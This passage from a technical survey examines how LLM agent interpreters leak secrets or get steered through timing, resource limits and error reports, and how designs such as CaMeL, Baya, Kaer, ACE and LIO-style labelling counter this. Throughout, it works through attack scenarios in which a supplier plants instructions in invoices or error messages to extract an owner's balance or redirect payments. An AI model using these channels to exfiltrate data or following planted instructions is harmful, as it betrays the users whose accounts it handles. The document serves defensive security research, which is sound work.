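But the remedy works only if no tool reveals the time. A reply from a public website often includes the time it was sent, so a program can get its two clock readings by fetching such a page before and after the `if`. Marking the readings as untrusted doesn't help, because that part of the label doesn't restrict who may read them. To protect the balance, the interpreter would have to label each reading with every secret that could have delayed the program before it.

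The other observer is the supplier, who has a clock of their own. Removing the interpreter's clock makes no difference to them.

A program can leak information through its running time without using an `if`. When the quarantined model reads the owner's bills and writes a line about each, it usually takes longer if there are more bills. If a program makes this call between two fetches, the time between them reveals something about the number of bills. Program-counter labels can't detect this leak because the same instructions run every time.

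Model calls vary in duration for many other reasons, which makes the supplier's measurements less reliable but still usable. Suppose the gap varies with a standard deviation of one second, and the supplier knows the average gap for each path. To be right 95% of the time, they need one run if the secret adds four seconds, 11 runs if it adds one second and about 1,080 if it adds a tenth of a second. The supplier can therefore easily detect an extra model call but would struggle to detect a few extra lines of Python. Attackers can also correct for some of the noise. *Queuing for Secrets* (2026) combines queueing theory with Bayesian statistics to account for the load on a server, whereas older attacks only compared samples of response times.

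### What outsiders have inferred from model traffic

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much an agent interpreter leaks through its running time. The closest measurements are of language models and agents in general, and most assume a different observer.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) considers someone who can watch encrypted traffic between a user and a model, such as an internet provider or another person on the same café Wi-Fi. The researchers sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the sensitive topic from the sizes and times of the packets in the streamed replies. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) similarly uses encrypted traffic to identify which agent somebody is using, and infers personal attributes from that.

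The supplier in the invoice example sees only two requests to their own server, not the stream of packets from the model in between. Many of the traffic attacks also depend on more than time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes one that identifies users' queries with over 90% accuracy by exploiting speculative decoding, in which a model drafts several tokens and then accepts some of them. According to the survey, this attack uses packet sizes and the boundaries between drafts, so its accuracy doesn't show what elapsed time alone would reveal.

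Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySniff*, measured time alone, but from inside the same machine. The target agent's system prompt told it either to ask before taking consequential actions or to go ahead. The attacker ran a separate process on the same graphics processor and timed its own work there, without seeing the agent's prompts or replies. It identified which instruction the agent had with 94% balanced accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Even on tasks where both instructions led to the same decision, accuracy was 89%. So private text in a prompt can change a model's timing without changing what the agent does. But the attacker had to know the task, measure both instructions beforehand and have the processor free of other customers' work, and a supplier with a web server has none of these advantages.

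In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), the attacker is a website that supplies content to the agent. It shows the agent conditional content and infers private information from the pages the agent then requests. The attack confirms that a website can be a useful observation point, but it relies on the agent's choices instead of its speed, so it does not show how large the timing leak is.

### Limits that turn a slow run into a failed one

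Interpreters need limits on steps, memory and time, or a faulty program could run forever at the owner's expense. But a limit can turn a difference in the amount of work into an exception, which is easier to observe. If the interpreter stopped the first program after three seconds, the second request would arrive if the balance was 40 but not if it was 15, so the supplier would no longer have to measure the gap.

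An attacker who controls some of the work can also choose where the failure begins. Take a program that goes through the supplier's invoice and then through the balance:

```
for line in invoice_lines:
    check(line)
for i in range(balance):
    set_aside(i)
page = fetch(PAYMENT_PAGE)
```

Suppose each repetition takes ten steps and the interpreter stops any program that exceeds 10,000. An invoice with 300 lines uses 3,000 steps, so the program reaches the fetch only if the balance is at most 700. With 500 lines, the balance must be at most 500. The supplier can find any balance from 0 to 1,000 with ten invoices by halving the range each time, as with the malformed value. Step counts are also the same in every run, so there is no noise to average out. The main obstacle is that a person might notice invoices with hundreds of lines.

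Time limits are less precise, but an attacker can use up time without writing a long document. *Speedbumps* (2026) describes adversarial text that makes speculative decoding less efficient, and cites attacks that make reasoning models think for much longer, sometimes while still producing a useful answer. Such text could also steer the agent. If it makes a fraud check time out, the planning model might leave that check out of the next program.

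*SPA* runs some tools in containers with no network access and a time limit. A timeout ends the request like any other failure, so it can leak one bit but can't lead to a new program.

Proving in advance that a program finishes doesn't remove the problem, because the program can still crash at run time. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012) give stack overflow as an example in *Addressing Covert Termination and Timing Channels in Concurrent Information Flow Systems*. Memory use can also leak information before it reaches any limit. Pedersen and Askarov leaked up to one byte per second through a garbage collector, the part of a language's software that reclaims unused memory and briefly delays the program when it runs. They could also observe the leak over a network connection similar to one in a data centre. Their attacks needed code written to leak, though, and a planning model that never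 reads untrusted data is unlikely to write such code. A garbage collector's pauses would also be hard to detect among model calls whose durations vary by seconds.

### A full store that must not report an error

A storage limit can give an attacker influence over the planning model. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents in which the planning model can't read untrusted data until the user, or a verifier acting for the user, confirms it. Until then, the model gets only an opaque reference to it. The paper's computer-checked integrity theorems assume the store is unlimited. A real store has a quota, and an attacker decides how much text a web page or tool reply adds to it.

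If the planning model received an error whenever the store was full, the attacker could choose whether to cause that error. For example, a supplier could send enough text to fill the store just before the agent saves a record of a disputed charge. The planning model might then write a program that skips the record, much as it might leave out the credit after a failed conversion.

PerMIT therefore requires the software to delete old untrusted data silently when the store is full. It also keeps failed searches silent. The planning model gets the same kind of reference whether the model that searches the untrusted store finds nothing useful or breaks down while looking. When the user has to confirm a long batch of values over several pages, the planning model gets one decision for the entire batch, because a decision per page would reveal how many pages the attacker's data filled. As a result,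 a single bad value forces the user to reject the whole batch.

Silent deletion also has a drawback, since an attacker can push out useful data by flooding the store. The software could notify the owner when this happens without passing the notice to the planning model.

The rule protects integrity in PerMIT because the deleted data was already untrusted. It wouldn't protect secrecy if private and public data shared a quota. A program that stores one private note for each thousand in the account could push a public note out of storage, and the note's absence from a later message would reveal something about the balance. Giving each label its own quota would prevent this.

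Jiang and colleagues concede that their proofs don't cover timing. The memory system gives the planning model no clock or step count, and if a tool reports a time, that value goes into the untrusted store like other tool output. This keeps timing from steering the planning model, but an outsider can still measure how long the system takes.

### Waiting for a fixed time

The simplest way to hide a delay is to make every run take as long as the slowest. In the first program, the interpreter would start a timer after the first fetch, do whatever work the balance requires and send the second request when the timer reaches, say, 60 seconds. If the work always finishes within that time, an observer learns nothing about the balance from the gap between the requests.

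*A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) explains that a program with constant running time must make fast computations take as long as the slowest, and must either cut its input short or reveal a maximum size. The delay is especially large for agents because a model call that usually takes four seconds may occasionally take a minute. If ten calls in a row are each padded to a minute, a task that normally takes 40 seconds takes ten minutes.

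A shorter timer reduces waiting, but the interpreter then needs a rule for model calls that overrun it. The supplier sees a delay if the interpreter holds back the second request until the model answers, and a missing request if it stops the program. To keep the guarantee, the interpreter has to send the second request on time whether or not the model has answered, and treat the missing answer as secret.

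Adding a random delay only slows the attacker down, though it takes less time on average. Suppose the interpreter adds a delay of 0 to 10 seconds, with every value equally likely, and the secret determines which of two paths runs, one exactly four seconds longer than the other. Then 40% of the gaps are too short or too long to have come from the other path, so six observations give the attacker a 95% chance of learning for certain which path ran. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, offers random delays as a low-overhead option for agents' outgoing messages, but acknowledges that only sending at a constant rate closes the channel completely.

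### Predicting the delay

Predictive mitigation avoids always waiting for the worst case, in exchange for a limited leak. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, place a "mitigator" between a program and the outside world. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The mitigator predicts that the program will have a request ready every five seconds.
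2. If a request is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the next five-second mark.
3. If no request is ready at a mark, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator doubles the interval to ten seconds.
4. It keeps to the new interval until another prediction fails, then doubles it again.

As long as the predictions hold, the times of the requests reveal nothing. The observer learns something only when the interval changes. Over a day, the interval can double at most 14 times, because each failure takes at least twice as long to reach as the one before. Each failure can come at one of at most 17,280 marks, or not at all, which gives about 14.1 bits. The total is therefore at most

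$$14 \times \log_2(17{,}281) \approx 197 \text{ bits.}$$

Without the mitigator, a program that signalled one bit with each five-second gap could leak 17,280 bits in a day. The mitigator's limit on the leak grows with the square of the logarithm of the running time. Askarov, Zhang and Myers show that mitigators of this general type can meet any chosen limit, but stricter limits make the system slower.

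The same researchers extended the idea to web services in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. This version makes a separate prediction for each type of request and can use any public information to do so. With $M$ requests of $R$ types, a maximum duration of $T_w$ and $l$ failures that each type may have before they slow down the other types, the leak is at most

$$\log_2(M+1) \times \big((R-1)(l+1) + \log_2(T_w+1) + 1\big) \text{ bits.}$$

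They tested it with a proxy between a browser and a real web page that needed 49 requests. When they grouped the requests by host and file type, loading took about 30% longer and the limit on leakage was 850 bits per 100,000 requests. With coarser groups, loading took almost three times as long.

For an agent, the types might be model calls, web requests and emails. With 1,000 requests, a 300-second maximum and the five tolerated failures used in the web test, the limit is about 212 bits. This is a worst case, but it is far more than the ten bits in the balance. Predictive mitigation is better at stopping an attacker from copying a large file than at protecting a single yes-or-no answer. In the first program, a five-second prediction hides a four-second model call. If the call takes seven seconds, the prediction fails only when the balance is low, so the supplier learns the whole bit.

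Slow calls would also cause many innocent failures, each of which makes later requests wait longer. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) makes a similar objection about virtual machines, whose workloads are hard to predict, and adds that the method delays harmless variations as well as harmful ones. Resetting the prediction to five seconds at the start of each task would keep the agent fast, but the leak limit would then apply to each task separately.

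An interpreter that has the whole program can limit delays to the parts whose duration depends on a secret. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) introduces a language with a `mitigate` command for these parts, and proves that any program that passes the language's checks leaks only a limited amount over time. An agent interpreter could insert the command around the `if` and leave the rest of the program at full speed.

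### Moving secret work to a separate thread

Stefan and colleagues take the secret work out of the gap instead of hiding how long it takes. Their system, a library for the programming language Haskell, originally had an operation that ran a secret computation and then returned to public work. The public work had to wait for the secret computation, so an observer could learn how long it took or whether it finished. They replaced the operation with two others, one that starts the computation in a new thread and one that waits for its result. Applied to the first program, the change looks like this:

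```
page = fetch(PRICE_PAGE)
job  = start_private(review_bills, balance, bills)
form = fetch(PAYMENT_PAGE)
save_for_owner(wait(job))
```

`review_bills` contains the `if` and the model call. `start_private` returns immediately, so the second fetch no longer waits for the model. `wait` raises the program-counter label to the result's label before it checks whether the job has finished. After that, the main program can save the plan for the owner but can't contact the supplier, regardless of the balance or whether the job ever ends.

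Ordinary threads without this rule would make matters worse. Stefan and colleagues give an example in which one thread prints "False" after a second. Another prints "True", but waits five seconds first if a secret is true. The order of the two words reveals the secret without any clock. An agent interpreter that runs tool calls in parallel could leak in the same way.

Their library closes leaks through non-termination and through the order of events. It only reduces what an outsider can learn by measuring time, using a mitigator with the doubling rule.

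This approach suits agents better than the other two because a slow model call delays only the owner's plan. It also handles limits if each private job has its own budget of steps, memory and time. When a job uses up its budget, `wait` can return a failure with a secret label while the public part of the program continues. With a shared budget, the private job could use up the steps that the public part needs, and the missing request would again reveal the balance.

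If a model provider limits how many calls an account can make per minute, private and public calls share that limit, and a private job with many calls could delay a public call or cause it to fail. The interpreter would have to reserve part of the allowance for public work. The approach also can't help when the owner wants the supplier to receive an answer that depends on the balance, because the program must wait for the private result before it sends anything.

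## Limiting what a failed run may report to the planning model

A planning model repairs a failed program more easily if it knows exactly what went wrong, but the most useful detail in an error report is often something the attacker wrote, such as the comma that made `int()` fail on the supplier's `12,400`. Several designs keep some way of repairing programs but restrict what the planning model learns about a failure. For the failed conversion, it would see roughly this:

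| What the software does | What the planning model sees |
|---|---|
| passes on the whole error | `ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '12,400'` |
| has a second model screen the text | the same text, unless the second model blocks it |
| censors the message | `ValueError` on line 2 |
| reports errors from a fixed list | "a value had the wrong format" |
| repairs programs only on made-up data | nothing |

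### Screening by a second model

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler and colleagues, who demonstrated the exception that created an administrator account, propose the mildest restriction. A second language model reads every exception and final result before the planning model does, and compares them with the user's request and what the program was supposed to do. If the text contains something like an instruction, or doesn't fit the task, the software withholds it.

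The researchers stopped all four of the attacks they tested, but they used the screen together with checks on the generated code, a sandbox and a similar screen for tool descriptions. They don't give separate results for each part, or say how many harmless errors the screen blocked.

The researchers didn't test an attacker who knew about the screen. Such an attacker could target the screening model, which is also a language model reading untrusted data, or write something that doesn't look like an attack. Legitimate error messages often include instructions (PostgreSQL adds hints to many of its errors), so the screen can't block every instruction. An error stating that the supplier's account has closed, followed by a new account number, may not even look like an instruction. It fits a request to pay an invoice, and the planning model might copy the number into its next program.

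The screen offers even less protection for secrets. If `int()` fails on a balance of `48,210.55`, the error message includes the balance, but it contains no instruction and matches the task, so nothing in it would cause the second model to block it.

### Censored exceptions

Software can instead remove the risky text by rule, so that no model has to judge it. CaMeL does this in its retry loop, though Garby and colleagues don't describe exactly what it removes. One natural rule keeps the exception's type and line number, and deletes the message if it derives from untrusted data. An attacker can't write an instruction in what remains, because Python's developers chose the exception names and the planning model wrote the code that the line number refers to.

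A rule like this is only as good as the labels. In CaMeL's interpreter, Garby and colleagues found that an untrusted value becomes trusted when a program inserts it into a string literal. Programs often build their own error messages in this way:

```
raise ValueError(f"Unexpected amount: {amount}")
```

If the censor relied on this message's label, it would let the attacker's words through. Deleting every message regardless of its label would prevent this, but it would also keep harmless, useful messages from the planning model.

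Even a perfect censor wouldn't provide the formal guarantee that Garby and colleagues find missing. The exception's type and line number still depend on the data, and the planning model uses them to write a program that starts with clean labels. The supplier who avoided a credit by writing it in a form that wouldn't convert needed only the type and line number to be reported. A guarantee would require the interpreter to label the report, and every program written after it, with the data that caused the failure.

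### Baya and its trusted error reports

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a web agent that restricts errors at their source. Its planning model never sees the live website. It writes a Python program that can use the site only through operations the developers prepared by hand. Each operation declares its argument types, requirements, effects and every way it can fail, such as an expired login or a missing record. If the program fails on the live site, the planning model receives that program and a diagnostic, and can write a replacement, up to three times.

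Only trusted code may write the diagnostic. The diagnostic can name an invalid parameter or a missing field, but it can't include stored data, values from successful replies, or anything in the request that came from the website. In the researchers' example, a product search fails because `category` isn't a valid filter. The planning model chose that filter, so the message contains nothing from an attacker. The model can use the message to replace the filter.

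#### Results on WebArena and WASP

WebArena is a set of tasks on working copies of several websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and GitLab (a service for managing software projects). On 581 of these tasks, Baya completed an average of 77.8% across three models. An agent that chose one action at a time completed 66.7% when it had both a browser and Baya's operations, and 55.1% with a browser alone. Baya's lead over the better of these two agents varied from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Baya was also slower and more expensive, at 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the agent that had the same operations.

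These figures show that an agent can do well with restricted error reports, but not how much the restriction hinders it. Chow and colleagues don't report how often Baya had to write a new program, and they don't compare restricted error reports with full ones.

WASP is a security benchmark that plants instructions on web pages. Baya followed none of them in 84 test cases, each run with three models. The instructions influenced the behaviour of agents that chose one action at a time in some way at average rates of 16.2% with Baya's operations and 25.5% without them. Attackers fully achieved their goal in only one of 12 combinations of agent, model and website, at a rate of 5.6%.

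WASP doesn't test the error channel. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), its injections are in the body of a GitLab issue or a forum post, and the user asks the agent to post a set comment or react with an upvote. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) adds that an agent can post the comment without reading the issue's description, where the injection is. A Baya program can therefore finish the task without fetching the attacker's text, so its errors are unlikely to contain that text. The attacks are also static and rarely succeed from start to finish, according to *ceLLMate* (2025).

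So Baya's 0% comes from separating planning from page content and is no evidence about the safety of its error reports. The masking study made WASP harder by making the choice of comment depend on what the description says, which would at least force a Baya program to process the text. A test of the error channel would have to put the instruction in a field that the program passes to an operation, then make that operation fail.

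#### When a website repeats what users wrote

In the product search example, the diagnostic includes the body of the website's reply, which the site's own software generates. The design is safe only if that software never repeats user content in an error message. Chow and colleagues state this assumption and treat an operation that violates it as outside their threat model.

But error messages often repeat the rejected value, as PostgreSQL's conversion errors do. Suppose a program reads a product name from a listing and passes it to a search, and the site returns an error that quotes the name. The planning model then reads text that the seller wrote. Chow and colleagues describe inspecting each site to identify its operations and data formats, but they don't report checking whether its errors repeat user content. Checking would be a lot of work, because GitLab's interface alone has 1,028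 operations.

A safer version of Baya would discard the website's wording and return one of the operation's declared errors. It could still report which parameter was wrong by taking the name from the operation's specification instead of copying it from the reply.

Errors in the program itself need the same treatment. A parsing failure can also lead to a new program, and Python's error message often quotes the text it couldn't parse. Chow and colleagues' policy excludes such values from the diagnostic, but they don't explain how the software recognises them.

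#### Reported result counts

A Baya program also reports how many results it found, so that an empty list doesn't look like a failure, but it doesn't report their contents. Anyone who can add entries to the list can influence this number. For the owner who pays a supplier 20 for each delivery on a statement, the first program might find 500 entries, report the count and then fail for another reason. If the planning model writes 500 into its next program, a number the supplier chose becomes a trusted constant.

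The number can also be secret, such as how many of the owner's customers are behind on their bills. Reporting "none", "one" or "several" would usually be enough for repairing a program, and would reveal at most 1.6 bits.

### How much a fixed list of errors can carry

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) removes free text from failure reports altogether. It coordinates several agents, any of which may be malicious. An agent that fails must pick the reason from a fixed list, and the planning model receives a template that names the problem and suggests permitted repairs. The planning model can change only the unfinished steps of the plan, using a fixed set of edits, and the revised plan must pass the policy checks.

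The researchers built a benchmark of tasks that require a change of plan and compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no defence, and with ControlValve, an earlier defence:

| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | Harmless tasks completed, Sol | Harmless tasks completed, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
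| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | – | – |

Most of the attacks that still worked against Kaer went through the agents' ordinary outputs, which it doesn't check by default. The templates made Kaer slightly less useful on some tasks.

A fixed list makes it possible to calculate the most that the reports can carry. Suppose there are eight error codes and the planning model sees at most three failures per task. It may see no failure, one of eight codes, one of 64 sequences of two codes, or one of 512 sequences of three:

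$$1 + 8 + 8^2 + 8^3 = 585 \text{ possible histories}, \qquad \log_2 585 \approx 9.2 \text{ bits}$$

This limit covers the whole task, and it holds even if the attacker can choose every code, as a malicious agent in Kaer can. Small additions to the report raise it quickly:

| Report after each failure | Reported failures | Possible histories | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| only that the program failed | up to 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
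| one of 8 codes | up to 1 | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| one of 8 codes | up to 3 | 585 | 9.2 bits |
| one of 8 codes and one of 20 line numbers | up to 3 | about 4.1 million | 22 bits |
| one of 8 codes and a result count from 0 to 1,000 | up to 3 | about 514 billion | 38.9 bits |

#### Why 9.2 bits are too few for an instruction

The 200 characters that Python quotes from a value it can't convert can carry about 1,300 bits, if each can be any of the 95 printable ASCII characters. That is enough for an attacker to include an address, an account number and a request. With eight codes, the attacker can only choose among 585 sequences of phrases that the developers wrote, none of which contains the attacker's address. The planning model could find an instruction in them only if it shared a secret code with the attacker.

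The attacker can still influence which repair the planning model tries. A code for "the credit has the wrong format" may be enough to make the model write a program that ignores the credit. Kaer's fixed set of edits helps because it restricts the repairs as well as the reports.

#### Why they may be enough for a short secret

A bank balance in whole thousands from 0 to 1,023 contains ten bits, so 9.2 bits would nearly reveal it. To use the channel, the supplier would plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model answer in one of eight ways, depending on the balance, each causing a different error. The first error code would narrow the balance to a range of 128 values, the second to 16 and the third to two.

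In practice the supplier would find this difficult. If neither the invoice nor the program changes, the same error is likely to occur each time, so three failures reveal only three bits. The supplier can do better if the program downloads the invoice again for every attempt, because they can then change the planted instruction. The codes also go to the planning model, so the supplier learns them only if they affect something the supplier can see. For example, the model might respond to a timeout by fetching a smaller page, and to a format error by fetching the same page again. An honest planning model does not need to respond to each of the eight codes in a visibly different way, so the leak through the codes is probably well below the limit.

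But the limit applies to each task separately. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. One task that leaks 9.2 bits would narrow these to about 17, and a second could identify the right one. The supplier can also learn directly by watching where each attempt stops, which the 9.2 bits don't include.

### Repairing the program before it touches real data

The planning model can safely read a full error report if the failed run contained no secrets and no untrusted data. RANDORI, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, does all its repairs under those conditions:

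1. The planning model writes a program for the user's request.
2. The program runs on made-up bank records. Tools that would pay someone or change a setting do nothing, and reading any file returns the same placeholder sentence.
3. If the program fails, the software adds the complete error message to the prompt and asks for another program.
4. Once a program works, or the attempts run out, the planning model writes a final version, which runs on the real account.

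An attacker can't affect this loop through an email or a file, because the loop never reads one. If the final version fails, the agent doesn't ask for another plan, so the failure can't influence the planning model. The banking results described earlier show that the agent can do well without retrying on real data.

The model rewrites the program after it passes the practice run. Garby and colleagues had to warn the model against keeping names and phrases from the made-up records, and have it use the quarantined model to find the right entries in the real ones. The software checks the rewritten program's syntax but doesn't give it a practice run, so any other mistake in the rewrite appears only when the program runs on the real account.

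Practice also misses failures that depend on the real data. If every file contains the same placeholder sentence, practice can't reveal to the planning model that this supplier writes `12,400` with a comma. It also misses policy refusals, because RANDORI doesn't raise label errors during practice. A program can run without errors on made-up data and then stop at its first real payment because the recipient's account number came from an untrusted file. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating the labels during practice, which would turn many of these refusals into errors that the planning model can fix before the real run.

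Baya also tests its programs before the live run, but it does so to check that a program detects faulty replies from the website and stops with a report instead of returning a wrong answer. The planning model writes the tests along with the program, and they replace every reply from the website with an invented one. The invented replies include server errors, empty lists, missing fields and dates that the program can't read.

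Chow and colleagues give an example of a mistake that these tests can't catch. A site's documentation marks the quantity as optional when a user adds clothing to a wishlist, but the real site returns an error if the quantity is missing. The planning model invents the test replies from the same documentation, so a request without a quantity passes the tests. The mistake appears only on the live site, so Baya still needs a retry loop and a restricted report.

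The planning model tests only the malformed values it thought of, so an attacker can also look for one it missed that makes the program fail. Testing is more useful against innocent mistakes. If it removes most of them, the developers can allow fewer retries on real data. With eight error codes, allowing one reported failure instead of three reduces the limit on what failures can reveal from 9.2 bits to 3.2.

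### No report to any planning model

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for running third-party apps that has no retry loop for failed runs. Its planning model writes the program from the user's request alone, without a list of the user's installed apps. The software then matches each step to an app, checks where data may flow and runs the program. An app's output remains a value of a declared type, and the system never puts it in a model's prompt. If an app exceeds its time limit, the software stops it and reports the failure to the process running the program, not to a model.

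Li and colleagues show the benefit with an attack on IsolateGPT, an earlier system in which a model reads each app's output before choosing the next step. The user asks two ride-hailing apps for a fare. The first app returns a false warning that all fare apps are compromised. IsolateGPT then stops without querying the second app and reports a technical problem to the user. In ACE, no model reads the warning, so the warning can't stop the request to the second app.

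ACE also prevented every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which an app's output contains an instruction to use another app. With its best pair of models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, it completed 75.2% of the users' tasks. It chose the right app in 82.1% of cases, and 91.7% of those ran without an error. Failed runs therefore lowered the completion rate by about seven percentage points, the most that retrying after an execution error could have recovered in this test. Both models are well behind current ones, so the loss might be smaller today.

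Li and colleagues leave side channels out of scope. A program that stops halfway still leaks a bit of information to the supplier, as in *SPA*.

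## Interpreters that label errors and control flow, and what has been proved about them

An interpreter can also let the program handle its own errors, provided it labels each error as strictly as the data that caused it. It then applies the same policy checks to a failure that depends on a secret as it does to the secret. Researchers worked out how to do this for ordinary programming languages more than a decade before anyone applied it to agents.

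### Exceptions with labels in LIO

LIO, the Haskell library described earlier that can move secret work to a separate thread, keeps one "current label" for the whole running computation. This label rises whenever the program opens a labelled value, and it restricts everything the program does afterwards.

Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012) added exceptions to this scheme in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*. An exception takes the current label when the program throws it, since the program may have reached that line only because of something it had read. Before a handler runs, LIO raises the current label to include the exception's label, so the handler can't do anything visible to people who aren't allowed to know about the failure.

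Take the failed conversion from earlier, in which a planted instruction makes the quarantined model answer with a number if the balance is 511 or less and with a word otherwise:

```
answer  = quarantined_model("How much of this invoice can we pay today?", email, balance)
payable = int(unlabel(answer))
page    = fetch(PAYMENT_PAGE)
```

Opening the answer with `unlabel` raises the current label to "owner only, untrusted" before the conversion starts. LIO then refuses the fetch if the conversion works, and the program never reaches the fetch if it doesn't. The supplier's log is empty either way, so nothing leaks, but the program can no longer contact the supplier.

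LIO's `toLabeled` operation avoids this by running part of the program in a block. The program chooses the result's label in advance, the current label outside the block does not change, and the result comes back sealed. In the example, the block would contain only the conversion, and the fetch would follow it.

An exception that escaped from the block would bring the leak back. Stefan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a function that throws an exception only if a secret is true, and warn that the usual jump to the nearest handler can leak the secret. A handler outside the block doesn't fix this, because it raises the current label only in the run that fails. The block has to keep the exception inside its sealed result:

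| Design | Balance of 400 | Balance of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| no block | conversion works, LIO refuses the fetch | conversion fails, no fetch |
| exception escapes from the block | conversion works, fetch | conversion fails, no fetch |
| exception stays in the sealed result | conversion works, fetch | conversion fails, fetch |

Only the second design leaks, and only the third lets the program fetch the page at both balances.

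According to *IFC Inside* (2015), LIO's original labelled exceptions were too complex and interacted incorrectly with its "clearance", an upper limit on the current label. Errors in purely computational code, such as a division by zero, also always reached the trusted code around the program, so untrusted code could cause a denial of service. A failed `int()` is the same kind of error, and in an agent the trusted code around the program includes the retry loop. LIO later adopted a simpler treatment of exceptions.

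Clearance can prevent some failures from depending on a secret. If the code that deals with the supplier has a clearance that excludes the balance, LIO stops it from opening the answer, whatever the answer is. Stefan and colleagues use clearance in this way against code that reads a secret and then loops forever if the secret has a particular value.

### Errors kept as ordinary values

A language can also treat every error like the sealed one, without a block. Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues wanted this for long-running servers (*All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us*, 2013). Earlier designs that labelled individual values shut down the whole system when they detected a forbidden flow, so an outsider could stop a server by sending it data that triggered one.

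Their solution combines delayed exceptions with public labels. With a delayed exception, a failed operation returns a "not-a-value" instead of a result, much as floating-point arithmetic returns "not a number" for zero divided by zero. At a balance of 400, `payable` would contain a number, and at 600 it would contain a not-a-value with the same label. The next line fetches the payment page in both cases. The program handles the error only when it uses `payable`, for example when it saves the figure for the owner.

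Public labels let a program read a value's label without learning a secret, so it can check whether an action is allowed before trying it. This works only if the label doesn't depend on a secret, so the program has to fix the label before a secret decides which branch runs, as with the block in LIO.

Delayed errors have a drawback for agents, because a failure no longer stops the lines that follow. Suppose a program checks an invoice for fraud and then pays it. If the check fails with an ordinary exception, the program stops before the payment. If the check returns a not-a-value that the program never tests, the payment goes out. The planning model would have to make every important action depend explicitly on the checks before it, and forgetting to test a result would be more dangerous than it is in Python.

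Neither approach covers the retry loop by itself. A labelled error may still contain a sentence the supplier wrote, and the label has no effect if ordinary software outside the interpreter copies that sentence into the planning model's prompt.

### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

LLMbda, the formal language by Garby and colleagues, closes this gap by labelling the conversation with the model too. The main rules are:

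1. When a program sends the model a message, the interpreter adds the message's label to the conversation's label.
2. If the model replies with code, that code runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label.
3. A program may send a message only if its program-counter label is no more restrictive than the conversation's label. Otherwise the interpreter stops it.

The third rule applies "no sensitive upgrade", described earlier for variables, to conversations.

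Together, these rules cover both ways an error can reach the planning model. If the program sends the supplier's malformed `12,400` back with a request for a new program, the conversation becomes untrusted. The new program then runs under an untrusted program-counter label, and a payment tool that requires a trusted recipient rejects even an address that the model wrote itself. If the program sends only "try again", but does so because of the result of a secret comparison, the program-counter label is secret while the conversation is public, so the interpreter blocks the message.

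A retry loop that follows these rules is safe but not very useful, so RANDORI, the agent written in LLMbda, repairs its programs on made-up data.

A program in the language creates its own quarantined model, rather than relying on a fixed division between a planning model and a quarantined one. It forks the conversation, clears the copy and asks its question there. When the fork ends, the interpreter restores the original conversation and its label, and the answer keeps the label of the data in the question.

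### Testing a label without revealing it

Tools in LLMbda enforce policies by testing labels, and these tests can leak information. Suppose a report is labelled "owner and accountant" if the balance is low and "owner only" if it is high. The supplier may not read the report in either case, so the two runs should look the same to the supplier. But if a program tests whether the accountant may read the report and the result is public, the program can pass that result to the supplier, who then learns whether the balance is low or high.

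Garby and colleagues avoid this by giving the answer the label the program tests against, combined with the program-counter label. Here the yes or no would carry the label "owner and accountant", so the supplier couldn't see it.

This works for any system of labels. An observer who can see the answer can also see any data that passes the test, because such data has a label no more restrictive than the one in the test. So if that observer can't see the data, the answer is "no" in every run. An earlier rule by Austin and colleagues attached only the program-counter label to the answer, which is safe with only two labels, public and secret, but not in the example above.

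### A noninterference theorem for programs that ask a model

Garby and colleagues compare probabilities in their version of termination-insensitive noninterference, rather than single results as is usual. Comparing single results doesn't work for a program that queries a language model, because two runs with identical inputs can end differently.

Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the conversations at the start of two runs and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the programs, including their data. Write $\sim_m$ for "looks the same to an observer $m$". For each possible final result $q$, as $m$ sees it, let $\mu_0(q)$ and $\mu_1(q)$ be its probability in the two runs. The probabilities for a run add up to less than 1 if it might not finish. The theorem is that for every observer $m$,

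$$C_0 \sim_m C_1,\; e_0 \sim_m e_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\,\omega:\;\; \mu_0 \le \omega,\;\; \mu_1 \le \omega,\;\; \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

If the observer can't tell the two inputs apart, a single set of probabilities $\omega$, totaling at most 1, must give each result at least the probability it has in either run. The two runs' result probabilities could then become identical just by the runs finishing more often.

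Suppose a program asks a model which day to pay the supplier and sends the answer. The table compares its results at a balance of 400 with two possibilities at 600:

| Result | Balance of 400 | Balance of 600, allowed | Balance of 600, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday" | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| "Monday" | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| doesn't finish | 0% | 40% | 0% |

In the allowed case, the program fails whenever the model picks Monday, and the first column can serve as $\omega$. No $\omega$ works in the forbidden case, because it would have to give each day at least 60%, for a total of at least 120%.

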